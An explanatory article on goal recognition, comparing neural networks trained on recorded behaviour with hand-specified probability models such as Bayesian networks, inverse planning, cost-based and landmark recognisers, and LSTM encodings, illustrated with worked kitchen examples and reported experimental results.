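# Neural networks that infer other agents' goals from behaviour, compared with hand-specified probability models

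## Goals, observed actions and conditional probabilities

Goal recognition is the task of estimating which goal an agent is pursuing from observations of its behaviour. The agent can be a person, a robot or a computer program, and the observer is usually a program. *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues, 2022) lists applications including computer games, smart homes, network security and finance. For a long time, goal recognisers depended on models, written by experts, of how an agent with a given goal would act. A newer approach trains neural networks on recorded behaviour to learn regularities that an expert would otherwise have to write down.

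Goal recognition is easy to confuse with activity recognition and plan recognition. Activity recognition labels what the agent is currently doing, such as washing dishes, usually from low-level data like video or accelerometer readings. Plan recognition estimates the goal together with the whole series of past and future actions leading to it. The boundaries between these tasks depend on the level of description. In an example from the review *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition*, going to the bakery is the goal of opening the front door, but also an action towards getting bread.

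The observer starts with a trace and a list of candidate goals. The trace is the ordered record of the agent's observed actions or positions, and it may have gaps. The observer divides its probability among the goals on the list. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) requires this list to be exhaustive and mutually exclusive, meaning that the agent pursues exactly one goal on it. Most work also assumes what *A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* (Amado, Paster Shainkopf and colleagues) calls keyhole recognition, in which the agent does not know that anyone is watching, so the observer can ignore the possibility that the agent is helping or deceiving it.

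### Bayes' rule

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. A conditional probability distribution gives the probability of every possible outcome under one condition, and these probabilities add up to 1. Suppose an observer watches someone in a kitchen who wants either tea or coffee, and records which of three objects the person reaches for. Each row of the table starts with a conditional probability distribution over those objects.

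| Goal | Kettle | Mug | Grinder | Kettle, then mug | Probability of the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.21 | 0.7 |
| Coffee | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 | 0.3 |

The table runs from goals to actions, while the observer needs to go from actions to goals. Bayes' rule makes the turn. For a goal g, a trace O and candidate goals h,

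P(g | O) = P(O | g) × P(g) / Σ P(O | h) × P(h),

where the sum runs over all candidates, g included. P(g) is the prior, the probability of the goal before any observation. P(O | g) is the likelihood, the probability of the observations given the goal. P(g | O) is the posterior, the probability of the goal after observation. The denominator only rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

After the person reaches for the kettle and then the mug, the likelihoods are 0.21 for tea and 0.09 for coffee. They need not add up to 1, because they are probabilities of the same observation under different goals. With equal priors of 0.5, the posterior probability of tea is 0.105 / (0.105 + 0.045) = 0.7. If the person then reaches for the grinder, which is eight times as probable under coffee, the probability of tea drops to about 0.23.

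Multiplying 0.60 by 0.35 treats the actions as independent once the goal is fixed, which is often untrue of real behaviour. The answer also depends on the prior. If this person makes coffee on four mornings out of five, the probability of tea after the same two actions falls to 0.37. Researchers rarely have such information, and according to *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024), earlier Bayesian accounts usually assumed equal priors and concentrated on the likelihood. A mistake in the list of candidate goals does more harm than a poor prior. Someone making hot chocolate also reaches for the kettle and the mug, but an observer that considers only tea and coffee, with equal priors, will still give tea a probability of 0.7.

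In a hand-specified model, people write either the table of conditional probabilities or the rule that produces them. One such rule is inverse planning, which infers an agent's goal from how well its behaviour fits a rational plan for reaching that goal.

### Neural networks and training

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers that encodes the trace. A single layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, adds a second set of adjustable numbers b, and applies a simple non-linear function γ to the result, giving γ(Wx + b). A deep network chains several layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. Without the non-linear functions, the chain would be equivalent to one multiplication and one addition.

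Training sets the network's weights. The designer collects traces paired with the agents' actual goals and chooses a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get worse. The training program then uses gradient descent, repeatedly calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the loss and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

To produce probabilities, the last layer of a goal recogniser typically gives one score per candidate goal, and a function called softmax converts the scores. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total:

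p(g) = exp(z(g)) / Σ exp(z(h)).

Scores of 2 for tea and 1 for coffee become probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for one example is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true goal. Here it is 0.31 if the person wanted tea and 1.31 if the person wanted coffee, and it grows without limit as the probability of the true goal approaches zero. Gradient descent can't minimise the more obvious loss, the number of wrong answers, because that number stays constant under small changes of the weights and then jumps, so its gradient is either zero or undefined.

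Softmax gives the same result as Bayes' rule with equal priors when its scores are the logarithms of the likelihoods. For the two likelihoods in the table, the scores are ln 0.21 and ln 0.09, and softmax returns exactly 0.7 and 0.3. A network can therefore give the same answer as a hand-specified model, although it learns its scores instead of calculating them from specified probabilities.

A network with many weights can memorise its examples, so its success on them says little about how it will do on new ones. Researchers therefore train the network on some of the examples, the training set, and test it on the rest, the test set. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition Meets Deep Learning* (Maynard, Duhamel and Kabanza, 2019) used 80 percent of its data for training and 20 percent for testing. Because both sets come from the same source, a good test score is evidence that the network will do well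 on similar cases, but much weaker evidence that it will do well with other agents or in other places.

### What a network can take over

A network can supply the likelihood, which Bayes' rule then combines with the prior. Nageris and colleagues train a separate policy for each candidate goal, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. They then measure how far the observed actions are from what each policy would do. Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, instead train one network to generate plausible paths to any given destination, and check which destination's paths best fit the positions observed so far. When the likelihood is learned this way, the prior remains a separate number that a person can inspect and change. Anschel and Keren's network also has no output tied to a particular candidate, so a user can change the list of goals without retraining it.

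A direct classifier maps a trace straight to a posterior over goals. In one of Maynard and colleagues' experiments, the networks received an agent's positions on a map and returned five probabilities, one for each possible destination. Nobody specified a likelihood or a prior, so the networks had to learn both from the examples. Chiari and colleagues give their network only the names of the observed actions, with no description of what the actions do or of the situation in which the agent began. Direct classifiers need training examples in which the goal is already known. Anschel and Keren argue that these classifiers are brittle when the trace is incomplete or the list of goals changes after training.

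Researchers often call both designs "model-free". Amado and colleagues use the term for any recogniser that starts without a predefined model of the agent's behaviour or the environment. Such a recogniser may or may not use Bayes' rule.

Some networks predict an agent's actions without using a list of goals. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network to watch a few past episodes of an unfamiliar agent and then estimate the probability of each possible next move in a new setting. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) separates this kind of prediction from plan recognition, because predicting the next action does not identify the action's goal. The two can overlap, however. Rabinowitz and colleagues also had their network predict which objects the agent would consume, which comes close to naming a goal in a small world with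 few objects.

### Measuring a recogniser

The most common measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the goal with the highest probability is the true one. When several goals tie for first, Maynard and colleagues pick one of them at random. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) follows an older convention and counts an answer as correct if the true goal is among those tied for first.

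The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Gusmão and colleagues tested goal recognition on a block-stacking task with about 20 candidate goals and a tenth of the actions visible. The language model GPT-OSS was correct in 63 percent of cases, against 44 percent for a recogniser that checks off landmarks, the actions that every successful plan for a goal must include. But the language model named 6.6 goals on average, while the landmark method named 1.3. The landmark method therefore had higher precision, the share of named goals that were right, at 38 percent against 20 percent.

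Top-1 accuracy also does not reflect how much probability the top-ranked goal received. The Brier score uses the whole distribution. For each prediction, the evaluator subtracts 1 from the probability of the true goal and 0 from the probability of every other goal, squares the differences and adds them up, then averages these sums over all predictions. The score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which means full confidence in a wrong goal every time. A common variant for two outcomes runs from 0 to 1, so scores from different papers are not always comparable. On the 0-to-2 scale, the kitchen observer's prediction of 0.7 for tea scores 0.18 if the person wanted tea and 0.98 if the person wanted coffee.

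The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that an observer gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probabilities. For example, if 70 percent of people who reach for the kettle and then the mug want tea, an observer who reports 0.7 has an expected score of 0.42, while one who rounds up to 1 has an expected score of 0.6 (lower is better). Cross-entropy is also strictly proper.

How an observer spreads its probability over possible goals matters most while the behaviour is still ambiguous. Cars bound for different exits of a roundabout follow the same arc at first, and a sound observer should spread its probability over the exits until a car begins to turn off. Top-1 accuracy is the same for that observer as for one that has already put 0.99 on a single exit, provided both favour the same exit. In Anschel and Keren's tests on pedestrians at real intersections, a direct classifier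 had slightly higher top-1 accuracy than a particle filter, which relies on a hand-written model of motion (57.1 against 54.2 percent). The classifier's Brier score was slightly worse, 0.39 against 0.36. Both differences are within the margins of error, so the tests do not show which method is better on either measure.

A system is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its answers are correct. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) gives the example of a system that states 0.7 for each of ten answers. It is perfectly calibrated on those ten if seven are correct, and overconfident if only five are. The definition in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) applies to groups of predictions, so a well-calibrated 0.7 for tea does not guarantee anything about this particular morning. Evaluators usually sort predictions into bins by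 confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. The resulting error depends on the choice of bins and tends to be too high when each bin has few cases. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because if half of all visitors to the kitchen want tea, an observer who always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated without having learned anything from watching them.

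Researchers often find that classifiers are overconfident, but they disagree about the cause. Anschel and Keren blame cross-entropy training, which pushes probability onto the labelled goal even when the trace fits several. This cannot be the whole explanation, because cross-entropy is strictly proper. If seven of ten identical training traces end in tea, a predicted probability of 0.7 for tea gives the lowest loss. According to Lane, the usual explanation is instead that large models memorise their training examples and then maximise their confidence. Lane also cites work in which certain simple classifiers stay overconfident even with plenty of data, and other work in which some recent networks are among the best calibrated.

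All of these scores depend on observability, the share of the agent's full course of action that the observer sees. The term covers two set-ups, and equal percentages under the two do not mean equally hard problems. In most of the planning literature, actions can be missing from any part of the plan. Gusmão and colleagues define the trace this way, with the remaining actions kept in their original order; if the observer sees k of m actions, observability is 100 × k/m percent. Maynard and colleagues instead cut the record off after its first 25, 50 or 75 percent, as for an observer who has to guess the goal before the agent reaches it. Suppose a plan has ten actions and only the last one reveals the goal. A trace that keeps each action with a probability of 0.3 includes that last action about three times in ten, whereas a trace of the first three actions never does.

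## Probability models written by hand

The tea-and-coffee table has six numbers, and anyone who knows the kitchen could fill it in. With hundreds of situations and dozens of goals, nobody can write every number directly. The main hand-specified methods therefore differ in how much people write and how much a program calculates from what they wrote.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. In a kitchen network, one arrow might run from the goal to "boils water" and another from "boils water" to "reaches for the kettle". Once someone has filled in the tables, standard algorithms can calculate the probability of any variable given the observed ones. However, the tables grow quickly as more arrows are added. If ten yes-or-no variables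 point to another yes-or-no variable, its table needs 1,024 probabilities.

Charniak and Goldman (1991), in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, had a program construct the Bayesian network. People write general facts about the world in a logical language, and rules for turning those facts into a network. The program then builds the network and looks for the most probable plans. People don't have to draw a diagram for every case, but they still have to supply the probabilities of actions given goals.

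Charniak and Goldman (1989), in *Plan Recognition in Stories and in Life*, studied how the presence of an object affects guesses about someone's plan. A single parameter seemed to separate "story-like" from "life-like" answers. When a story mentions a coffee grinder, the reader expects somebody to use it, because writers mostly mention things that matter. A grinder on a real worktop may have been there for weeks, so seeing it is weaker evidence that somebody plans to use it. An expert who sets the parameter to suit stories will therefore get poor answers in real life, and vice versa.

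### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, replaced the table with a general principle, which is that agents tend to reach their goals efficiently but make some mistakes. They describe the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision problem. This is a list of the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the results and costs of those actions. For each goal g, a planning algorithm calculates the value Q of taking action a in situation s, which is minus the expected cost of taking that action and then carrying on to the goal. Softmax turns the values into probabilities:

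P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b, g)),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The constant β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. Suppose only two moves are available, and the goal costs 5 in total by one and 6 by the other. The better move has a probability of 0.88 at β = 2 and 0.62 at β = 0.5. Multiplying such probabilities along the trace gives the likelihood for Bayes' rule. People have to supply the map, the possible moves and their costs, the candidate goals, the prior and β.

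Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a small circle, described as an intelligent alien, move through a maze of 17 by 9 squares with three marked goals. The animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and rated which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. The researchers compared these ratings with three inverse planning models and with a simple rule that looks only at the latest movement. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

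| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal, in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Fixed goal, with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Goal that may change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

In the first experiment, the simple rule did nearly as well as the best planning model, because all four models made similar predictions on most paths. They differed mainly in mazes where a wall had a gap. When an alien went around the wall although the gap was a shorter way to goal B, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even while the alien's latest steps fitted both. The planning models reproduced this, whereas the rule rated the two goals almost equally. In the second experiment, the two models with a fixed goal did much worse than the others because they had to give the same answer for every point on a path, whereas people's answers changed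 along the way.

The correlations measure agreement with people, who can be wrong about a goal. The correlations also depend on constants that the researchers fitted to people's ratings. The changing-goal model matched the first experiment best with β = 2 and a 25 percent chance of a new goal after each step, and the second with β = 0.5 and a 65 percent chance. A designer who has to choose the constants in advance doesn't have such ratings.

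### Comparing the costs of plans

A year later, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, Ramírez and Geffner showed that an ordinary planner could supply the likelihood. The expert writes a domain description listing the facts that can be true, the starting state, and the conditions, effects and cost of each action. The expert also lists the goals and their priors and chooses β. For each goal, the planner then searches for the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions in their observed order and the lowest-cost plan that does not.

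Let Δ be the cost of the plan that fits the observations minus the cost of the plan that does not. Ramírez and Geffner make the probability of each alternative proportional to exp(−β × cost). Since the agent's behaviour must either fit the observations or not, the two probabilities add up to 1, which gives

P(o | g) = exp(−βΔ) / (1 + exp(−βΔ)).

A negative Δ means the agent would have had to go out of its way to avoid the observed actions, so the goal predicts them well. A positive Δ means the observed actions are a detour.

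Suppose Δ is −2 for goal A and +2 for goal B. At β = 1 the likelihoods are 0.88 and 0.12, and with equal priors the posterior probability of A is 0.88. At β = 0.5 the same behaviour gives A a posterior probability of only 0.73. When the priors are equal, β changes the confidence but not the ranking, because the goal with the lowest Δ is always the most probable. With unequal priors, β can change the ranking too. If B has a prior of 0.8, the posterior probability of A is 0.65 at β = 1 and 0.40 at β = 0.5.

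Because the formula compares plans with and without the observed actions, it can distinguish goals that a simpler test can't. In one of Ramírez and Geffner's examples, an agent on a grid moves only horizontally and vertically, and its first step is upwards. All three possible goals lie above it, so the step is on a shortest path to each of them. But the middle goal is directly overhead, so reaching it without that upward step would take two extra moves, which gives it a Δ of −2. The goals to the left and right have a Δ of 0 because they can be reached just as quickly by starting sideways. With β = 1 and equal priors, the middle goal has a probability of 0.47 and the others 0.27 each.

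The formula also allows for some inefficiency in the agent's behaviour. Ramírez and Geffner's earlier method kept only those goals for which the observed actions belonged to an optimal plan. In their example, an agent wanders across an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six destinations, on a path that doesn't fit an optimal plan for any of them. The earlier method rejects all six, while the newer one favours three of the goals at first, then two, and finally only the true one.

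This tolerance depends on an approximation. For each goal, the formula compares the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations with the lowest-cost plan that doesn't, and ignores how many plans tie for lowest cost. Suppose a goal has four equally low-cost plans and only one of them fits the observations. An agent that picked among them at random would behave as observed a quarter of the time, but Δ is 0, so the formula gives 0.5. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this, and consider the approximation reasonable when low-cost plans are much more probable than high-cost ones and the best plans are unique or differ in cost.

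They tested the method on six sets of problems. In one, an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With a tenth of the actions visible and a planner that always finds the cheapest plan, the true word was always among the top-ranked goals, though on average six words shared first place. With 70 percent visible, an average of 1.27 words did. Using a fast planner that stops at the first plan it finds, the method never ranked the true word first when a tenth of the actions were visible, and did so in only 54 percent of cases when half were. Δ is a small difference between two costs, so an unnecessary step in either plan can change its sign. The fast planner did far better on the other five sets. In four of the six sets, including the blocks, the observed agents followed cheapest plans, so the results there don't show how well the method works when agents act inefficiently.

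Running a planner twice for every goal can take too long when an observer needs an immediate answer. For navigation, Maynard and colleagues describe a variant that sets Δ to the cost of reaching the goal from the agent's latest position minus the cost of reaching it from the agent's starting point. These costs can be calculated beforehand.

### Counting landmarks

*Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) scores goals by their landmarks instead of comparing whole plans. The expert again supplies a domain description and a list of goals, from which a program extracts each goal's landmarks. In the simplest version, a goal's score is the share of its landmarks that the agent has already reached.

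The score is easy to calculate, but it isn't a probability. Suppose tea has four landmarks and coffee has five, and boiling water is a landmark for both. Once the water has boiled, tea scores 0.25 and coffee 0.20. Tea scores higher only because its list is shorter. Converting such scores into a posterior requires another rule.

The method also has little evidence to use when agents can reach a goal in many different ways. Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Probability Vector Based Goal Recognition*, point out that the only landmarks in an open grid are the starting position and the goal, so counting landmarks gives no information about the steps in between. Their alternative uses every fact in the domain description. For each goal, it samples sets of actions that could help to achieve it and estimates the probability that each fact will become true along the way. Facts that are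 probable on the way to a goal raise its score, and facts that should never occur lower it.

Pereira and colleagues report that their recognisers were about as accurate as other leading methods, often more so, and substantially faster. Wilken and colleagues got less favourable results on 15 sets of standard problems. They measured precision as the chance that a goal picked at random from those the recogniser ranks first is the true one. With half of each trace visible, landmark counting reached 0.59, two methods that calculate whole plans reached 0.63 and 0.65, and the new method reached 0.72. The traces may explain part of the disagreement, because Wilken and colleagues reveal each plan from its beginning, so a landmark near the end stays hidden until late.

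Accuracy also varies widely between problems, which the averages don't show. On a set called Campus, landmark counting was right every time, even with only a tenth of the trace visible. On Kitchen, its accuracy was 0.33 with half the trace visible, while Ramírez and Geffner's earlier method reached 0.83. Someone choosing a recogniser for a new setting therefore can't rely on the overall ranking.

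### What a written model offers

None of these methods needs recorded behaviour before it can be used. Baker and colleagues argue for inverse planning because its general principle, that agents act efficiently, predicts behaviour even in situations nobody has observed. This is useful where examples are rare or collecting them would be intrusive, as in a private home.

To add a goal such as making hot chocolate, the expert includes it in the list and, if necessary, writes an action for heating milk. The planner then calculates its likelihood in the same way as for the other goals. The expert should also reconsider the priors, which have to add up to 1 over the longer list.

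A person can also check how a hand-written model reached its answer. For each goal, a cost-based recogniser can display the two plans it compared and their costs. If it rejects the true destination because its map lacks a footpath, a person can see that the plans leave out that path and add it to the map without changing the rest of the model.

### When the description is wrong

Such repairs are possible only if someone notices the error, and even a small omission from the model can cause problems. Maynard and colleagues argue that intentions are hard to express in a formal model, and that experts' descriptions are therefore often biased or inaccurate.

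*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) uses hierarchical task networks, with examples from cooking. In these networks, an expert writes down how each large task breaks up into smaller ones, until only simple actions remain. Making soup might break up into fetching an onion, chopping it and cooking. A recogniser that Höller and colleagues published in 2018 accepts a goal only if the goal's breakdown can account for every observed action. If a cook making soup picks up a plate, and the expert's breakdown of making soup includes no step involving a plate, the recogniser rejects soup as the goal, however well the other actions fit.

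Zhang and colleagues then ran the older recogniser on a trace of a cook preparing spaghetti carbonara, and it identified the dish correctly. When they inserted one action, adding milk to a second pot, its output changed to carbonara and vanilla pudding. When they instead inserted the action of adding spaghetti to a third pot, it returned no explanation. Both tests altered the same trace, so they show ways the recogniser can fail but not how often it fails.

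### Agents with habits

A correct map isn't enough if the agent systematically departs from efficient behaviour. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who leaves home for either a grocery in the northeast or a workplace in the southeast. Two routes to the grocery take the same time, but this person always prefers the one that starts north through a park. If the person sets off east one day, an observer who knows this habit will conclude that the workplace is more probable, but one who considers only distance can't tell, because the walk so far is equally efficient for both destinations.

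Ramírez and Geffner's formula has the same problem. If each destination also has an equally short route that starts in another direction, Δ is 0 for both and each likelihood is 0.5, whatever the value of β. Suppose the person starts eastwards on one in ten grocery trips and half of trips to work. With equal priors, the probability that a person who starts eastwards is going to work should be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or 0.83. A lower β can't produce this answer, because it makes the agent more erratic in general without favouring one of two equally good routes.

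Elhadad and colleagues instead learn the habits from recorded behaviour, training one policy for each goal by imitation. In the simplest of their three methods, behavioural cloning, the policy learns to predict the next action in the recorded examples. The recogniser then compares an observed trace with the actions each policy would have chosen, and picks the goal whose policy gives the smallest average squared difference.

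A test based on the park story used a 9-by-9 grid with two goals. The simulated agents always took a shortest path, but they went north and then east to one goal, and east and then south to the other. The test compared three imitation methods with a recogniser based on Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how valuable each action is for reaching a goal. It used the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found and runs from 0 to 1. With the first 20 to 40 percent of each path visible, the imitation methods all scored 1, while the Q-learning recogniser scored between 0.3 and 0.5, no better than chance.

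In another test the agents kept to the shortest path but made unnecessary turns before each move. With six goals and 30 percent of the path visible, the Q-learning recogniser scored 0.57 and behavioural cloning 0.84. For agents that made no unnecessary turns, the scores were 0.87 and 0.79. With these efficient agents, the Q-learning recogniser beat behavioural cloning at every number of goals and every level of observability, though the two other imitation methods sometimes beat it. Assuming efficiency helps when the assumption is true, particularly if the alternative is to learn from seven recorded paths per goal, as behavioural cloning did here. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and each run tested only three paths per goal.

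Another experiment, with a simulated robot arm, gives less direct evidence about efficiency. Each recogniser received 2 percent of each movement and picked one of four possible targets. The imitation methods beat a recogniser trained by reinforcement learning, even when a well-trained program moved the arm without added noise. Inefficient behaviour therefore can't be the whole reason the imitation methods did better.

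Neither of the rival recognisers used a planner or a hand-written domain description. Like planner-based methods, they assume that agents behave nearly optimally, so the results bear on that assumption but do not measure how well a planner-based recogniser would have done. The imitation methods also had examples from agents with exactly the habits that Elhadad and colleagues later tested them on. An expert who knew about the park could have given its paths a lower cost, and the planner would then have expected the northern route. Learning has the advantage that nobody needs to know about the habit beforehand.

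### Pauses and impossible goals

Most hand-specified recognisers use only the actions in a trace. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* gives the example of a guard who sees someone stop for a long time outside a locked room. The pause suggests that the person wanted to get in, but a standard planner finds no plan for entering the room, so the recogniser excludes that goal from the start.

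The study used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes to marked places. The 95 participants first solved puzzles themselves, some of which were impossible, and then guessed which of two goals another player was pursuing. Before seeing any move, they chose the solvable goal over the unsolvable one 61 percent of the time. Much of this preference seems to have been for easy goals in general. A prior based on the length of the shortest solution, with unsolvable goals counted as very hard, correlated at 0.91 with the participants' guesses. In this model, a goal's difficulty is 5 plus the length of its shortest solution, and its prior probability is inversely proportional to that difficulty, so a goal 10 steps away has twice the prior of one 25 steps away.

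Participants gave more weight to an informative action than to whether a goal was solvable. On maps made to test this, they assigned the solvable goal an average probability of 0.56 before the player moved. This probability rose to 0.81 when the player moved towards that goal and fell to 0.24 when the player moved towards the unsolvable one.

Pauses had a smaller effect. On maps with one easy and one hard goal, participants gave the easy goal a probability of 0.69 before the move, 0.86 after a quick move and 0.75 after the same move made slowly. On maps where a pause might mean that the player was choosing between two good routes, the corresponding probabilities after the move were almost the same, at 0.58 and 0.56. Adding pauses to the researchers' Bayesian model brought its estimates closer to participants' on the easy-goal maps but not overall.

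Pauses are informative about a person's goal, even though people make only modest use of them when guessing. When the participants played the puzzles themselves, they took an average of 2.84 seconds over the decisive move towards an easy goal and 7.75 seconds for a hard one. A recogniser that ignores timing discards this evidence about the actual goal. The study measured how well models match human guesses, so it doesn't show how many more goals a recogniser would get right if it used timing.

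The same study tested Ramírez and Geffner's likelihood, which matched people's guesses substantially worse than a likelihood from a planner that looks a limited number of steps ahead, moves, and then plans again. The researchers ran this planner 100 times for each goal and counted how often it chose the observed action. Combined with the prior for easy goals, the planner's likelihood gave the best match of all the models, even though nobody had trained it on the participants' play. A hand-specified model therefore doesn't have to treat agents as near-optimal, but someone must work out how the agents plan and write a program that plans in the same way.

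### New likelihoods for old planners

Researchers are still developing hand-specified likelihoods. Zhang and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test that failed on the carbonara with a three-stage model of how a goal could produce a trace. The agent first breaks the goal into simple actions, and breakdowns that take less effort are more probable. It then puts the actions in order, choosing at random among those possible at each point. If three actions are possible at first, then two, then one, each order has a probability of one in six. Finally, the model allows for the observer not knowing how much of the plan the agent has completed, and for actions that the observer missed.

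Adding up the probabilities of all possible plans would take too long, so Zhang and colleagues, like Ramírez and Geffner, approximate the sum with single plans. Zhang and colleagues use an existing planner to find one plan that fits the observations and another that need not fit them, whereas Ramírez and Geffner's second plan must not fit them. The likelihood is high when the best plan that fits the observations is nearly as probable as the best plan overall.

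They compared the model with Höller and colleagues' recogniser on meals of starters, main dishes and desserts, which could be combined in more than 1,000 ways. The table shows how often each ranked the correct meal first.

| Share of the plan completed | New model | Older recogniser | New model, a fifth of actions missing | Older recogniser, a fifth of actions missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.5% | 6.0% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
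| 40% | 44.0% | 32.6% | 21.8% | 22.0% |
| 60% | 75.5% | 80.9% | 59.5% | 73.0% |
| 80% | 80.3% | 91.5% | 66.0% | 86.0% |

The new model did better than the older recogniser early in the plan, when an observer can gain the most by weighing several explanations, but this advantage nearly disappeared when actions were missing. Later in the plan, the new model did worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the test data, in which every cook follows the lowest-cost plan, an assumption built into the older recogniser. A simplified version of their method, with a likelihood based only on plan costs, did about as well as the older recogniser in the later stages.

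The paper reports larger gains when the new model's three best guesses are counted. On a second set of problems, Monroe, those three guesses included the true goal 65 percent of the time after a tenth of the plan, against 30 percent for the older recogniser. This comparison favours the new model because the older recogniser returns only one answer.

In theory, the new model can also handle the stray milk in the altered carbonara trace. Zhang and colleagues prove that an unexplained action lowers a goal's likelihood without reducing it to zero, provided that the planner can insert actions from outside the task hierarchy and always finds a plan if one exists. They had no planner that could insert such actions, so they could not test this result on the trace.

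## How a network extracts features from behaviour

In the tea-and-coffee table, the probability of each action depends only on the goal. Suppose that people making coffee take a mug right after the kettle with a probability of 0.70, instead of the table's 0.30. The likelihood of the kettle and then the mug becomes 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 under coffee, the same as under tea, so with equal priors the probability of tea falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The table's 0.30 may still be right as an average over the whole morning, but the observer uses it just after the kettle, when the correct value is 0.70.

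An expert who notices this correlation can add a row for actions that follow the kettle, but a table covering every such correlation soon becomes unmanageable. With 10 goals, 20 possible actions and a memory of the last three actions, each goal has 20^3 = 8,000 possible histories. Each history needs 20 probabilities, of which 19 are free because they add up to 1. The table has 10 × 20^3 × 19 = 1,520,000 free numbers, and remembering a fourth action multiplies that by 20. A planner avoids the table by calculating what an efficient agent would do next, but it finds only the correlations that follow from its domain description.

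The table is hardly easier to fill from recorded behaviour. It has 80,000 rows, one for each combination of goal and history, and each row needs its own examples. A record of 80,000 actions would supply an average of one example per row, but many rows would have none.

A neural network applies the same weights to every history. A recurrent network, for example, processes a trace one action at a time and passes a list of numbers, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. It needs no extra weights to take more past actions into account. If it represents each action and each goal by 32 numbers and has a hidden state of 64 numbers, it needs about 35,000 weights to predict the next action under any of the goals: 960 for the representations, 33,024 for the recurrent layer and 1,300 for the output layer.

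Training on one history also changes the network's predictions for others, because the same weights process all of them. This improves predictions if similar histories lead to similar actions and worsens them otherwise. The network's features are the numbers in its hidden state, and what they can express depends partly on how the designer encodes the behaviour trace.

### Encoding an action

The simplest encoding is a one-hot vector, a list with one position for each possible value. The position for the value that occurred holds a 1, and all the others hold 0. In the kitchen, the kettle is encoded as (1, 0, 0), the mug as (0, 1, 0) and the grinder as (0, 0, 1).

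An action with several properties gets one such vector for each property. In *Goal Recognition with Markov Logic Networks for Player-Adaptive Games*, Ha, Rowe and colleagues (2011) studied Crystal Island, an educational game in which pupils investigate an outbreak of illness at a research camp. They described each action by its type (19 possibilities), its location (39) and the player's progress through the story (16). Listing these properties separately requires only 74 symbols, whereas giving every combination its own symbol would require 11,856, most of them rare.

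A designer can include earlier actions by placing the vectors of the last n actions side by side, an arrangement called an n-gram. In *Deep Learning-Based Goal Recognition in Open-Ended Digital Games*, Min, Ha and colleagues (2014) used up to five actions from the same game and the goals the player had already achieved, which gave the network up to 792 inputs.

An n-gram leaves out every action older than its window. Each position in the window also has its own weights, so a network that has learned to use "kettle, then mug" at the start of the window has to learn it again for the end. Maynard and colleagues worked around this by copying each short trace into every position where it fits, so a trace of two actions in a window of four becomes three training examples.

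One-hot vectors treat all actions as equally different. A learned embedding instead gives each action a short list of numbers, which start out random and change during training like any other weights. If two actions tend to precede the same goals, training can give them similar numbers, and what the network learns about one then carries over to the other. *Deep LSTM-Based Goal Recognition Models for Open-World Digital Games*, by Min, Mott and colleagues, describes each action by ten properties, seven of which list previously achieved goals. The network replaces each property with 20 learned numbers, so 200 numbers represent one action.

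### Carrying information along the trace

Simple recurrent networks have trouble learning from early actions. Training traces each action's effect on the final error through all the later steps. If every step halves that effect, an action ten steps back has about a thousandth of its original effect, and gradient descent hardly adjusts the weights to account for it.

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reduces this problem with memory cells controlled by gates. Each gate is a small layer whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. At every step, a cell's value c changes according to

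c(t) = f × c(t − 1) + i × k,

where k is a candidate value calculated from the current action and the previous hidden state. The forget gate f sets how much of the old value to keep, and the input gate i sets how much of the candidate to add. An output gate then sets how much of the cell's value enters the hidden state. If a cell records that the person has touched the kettle, a forget gate of 0.99 preserves 90 percent of the value after ten more actions, while one of 0.5 preserves 0.1 percent. The gates depend on the current action, so a network could learn to keep the record while the person moves about the kitchen and clear it when they leave.

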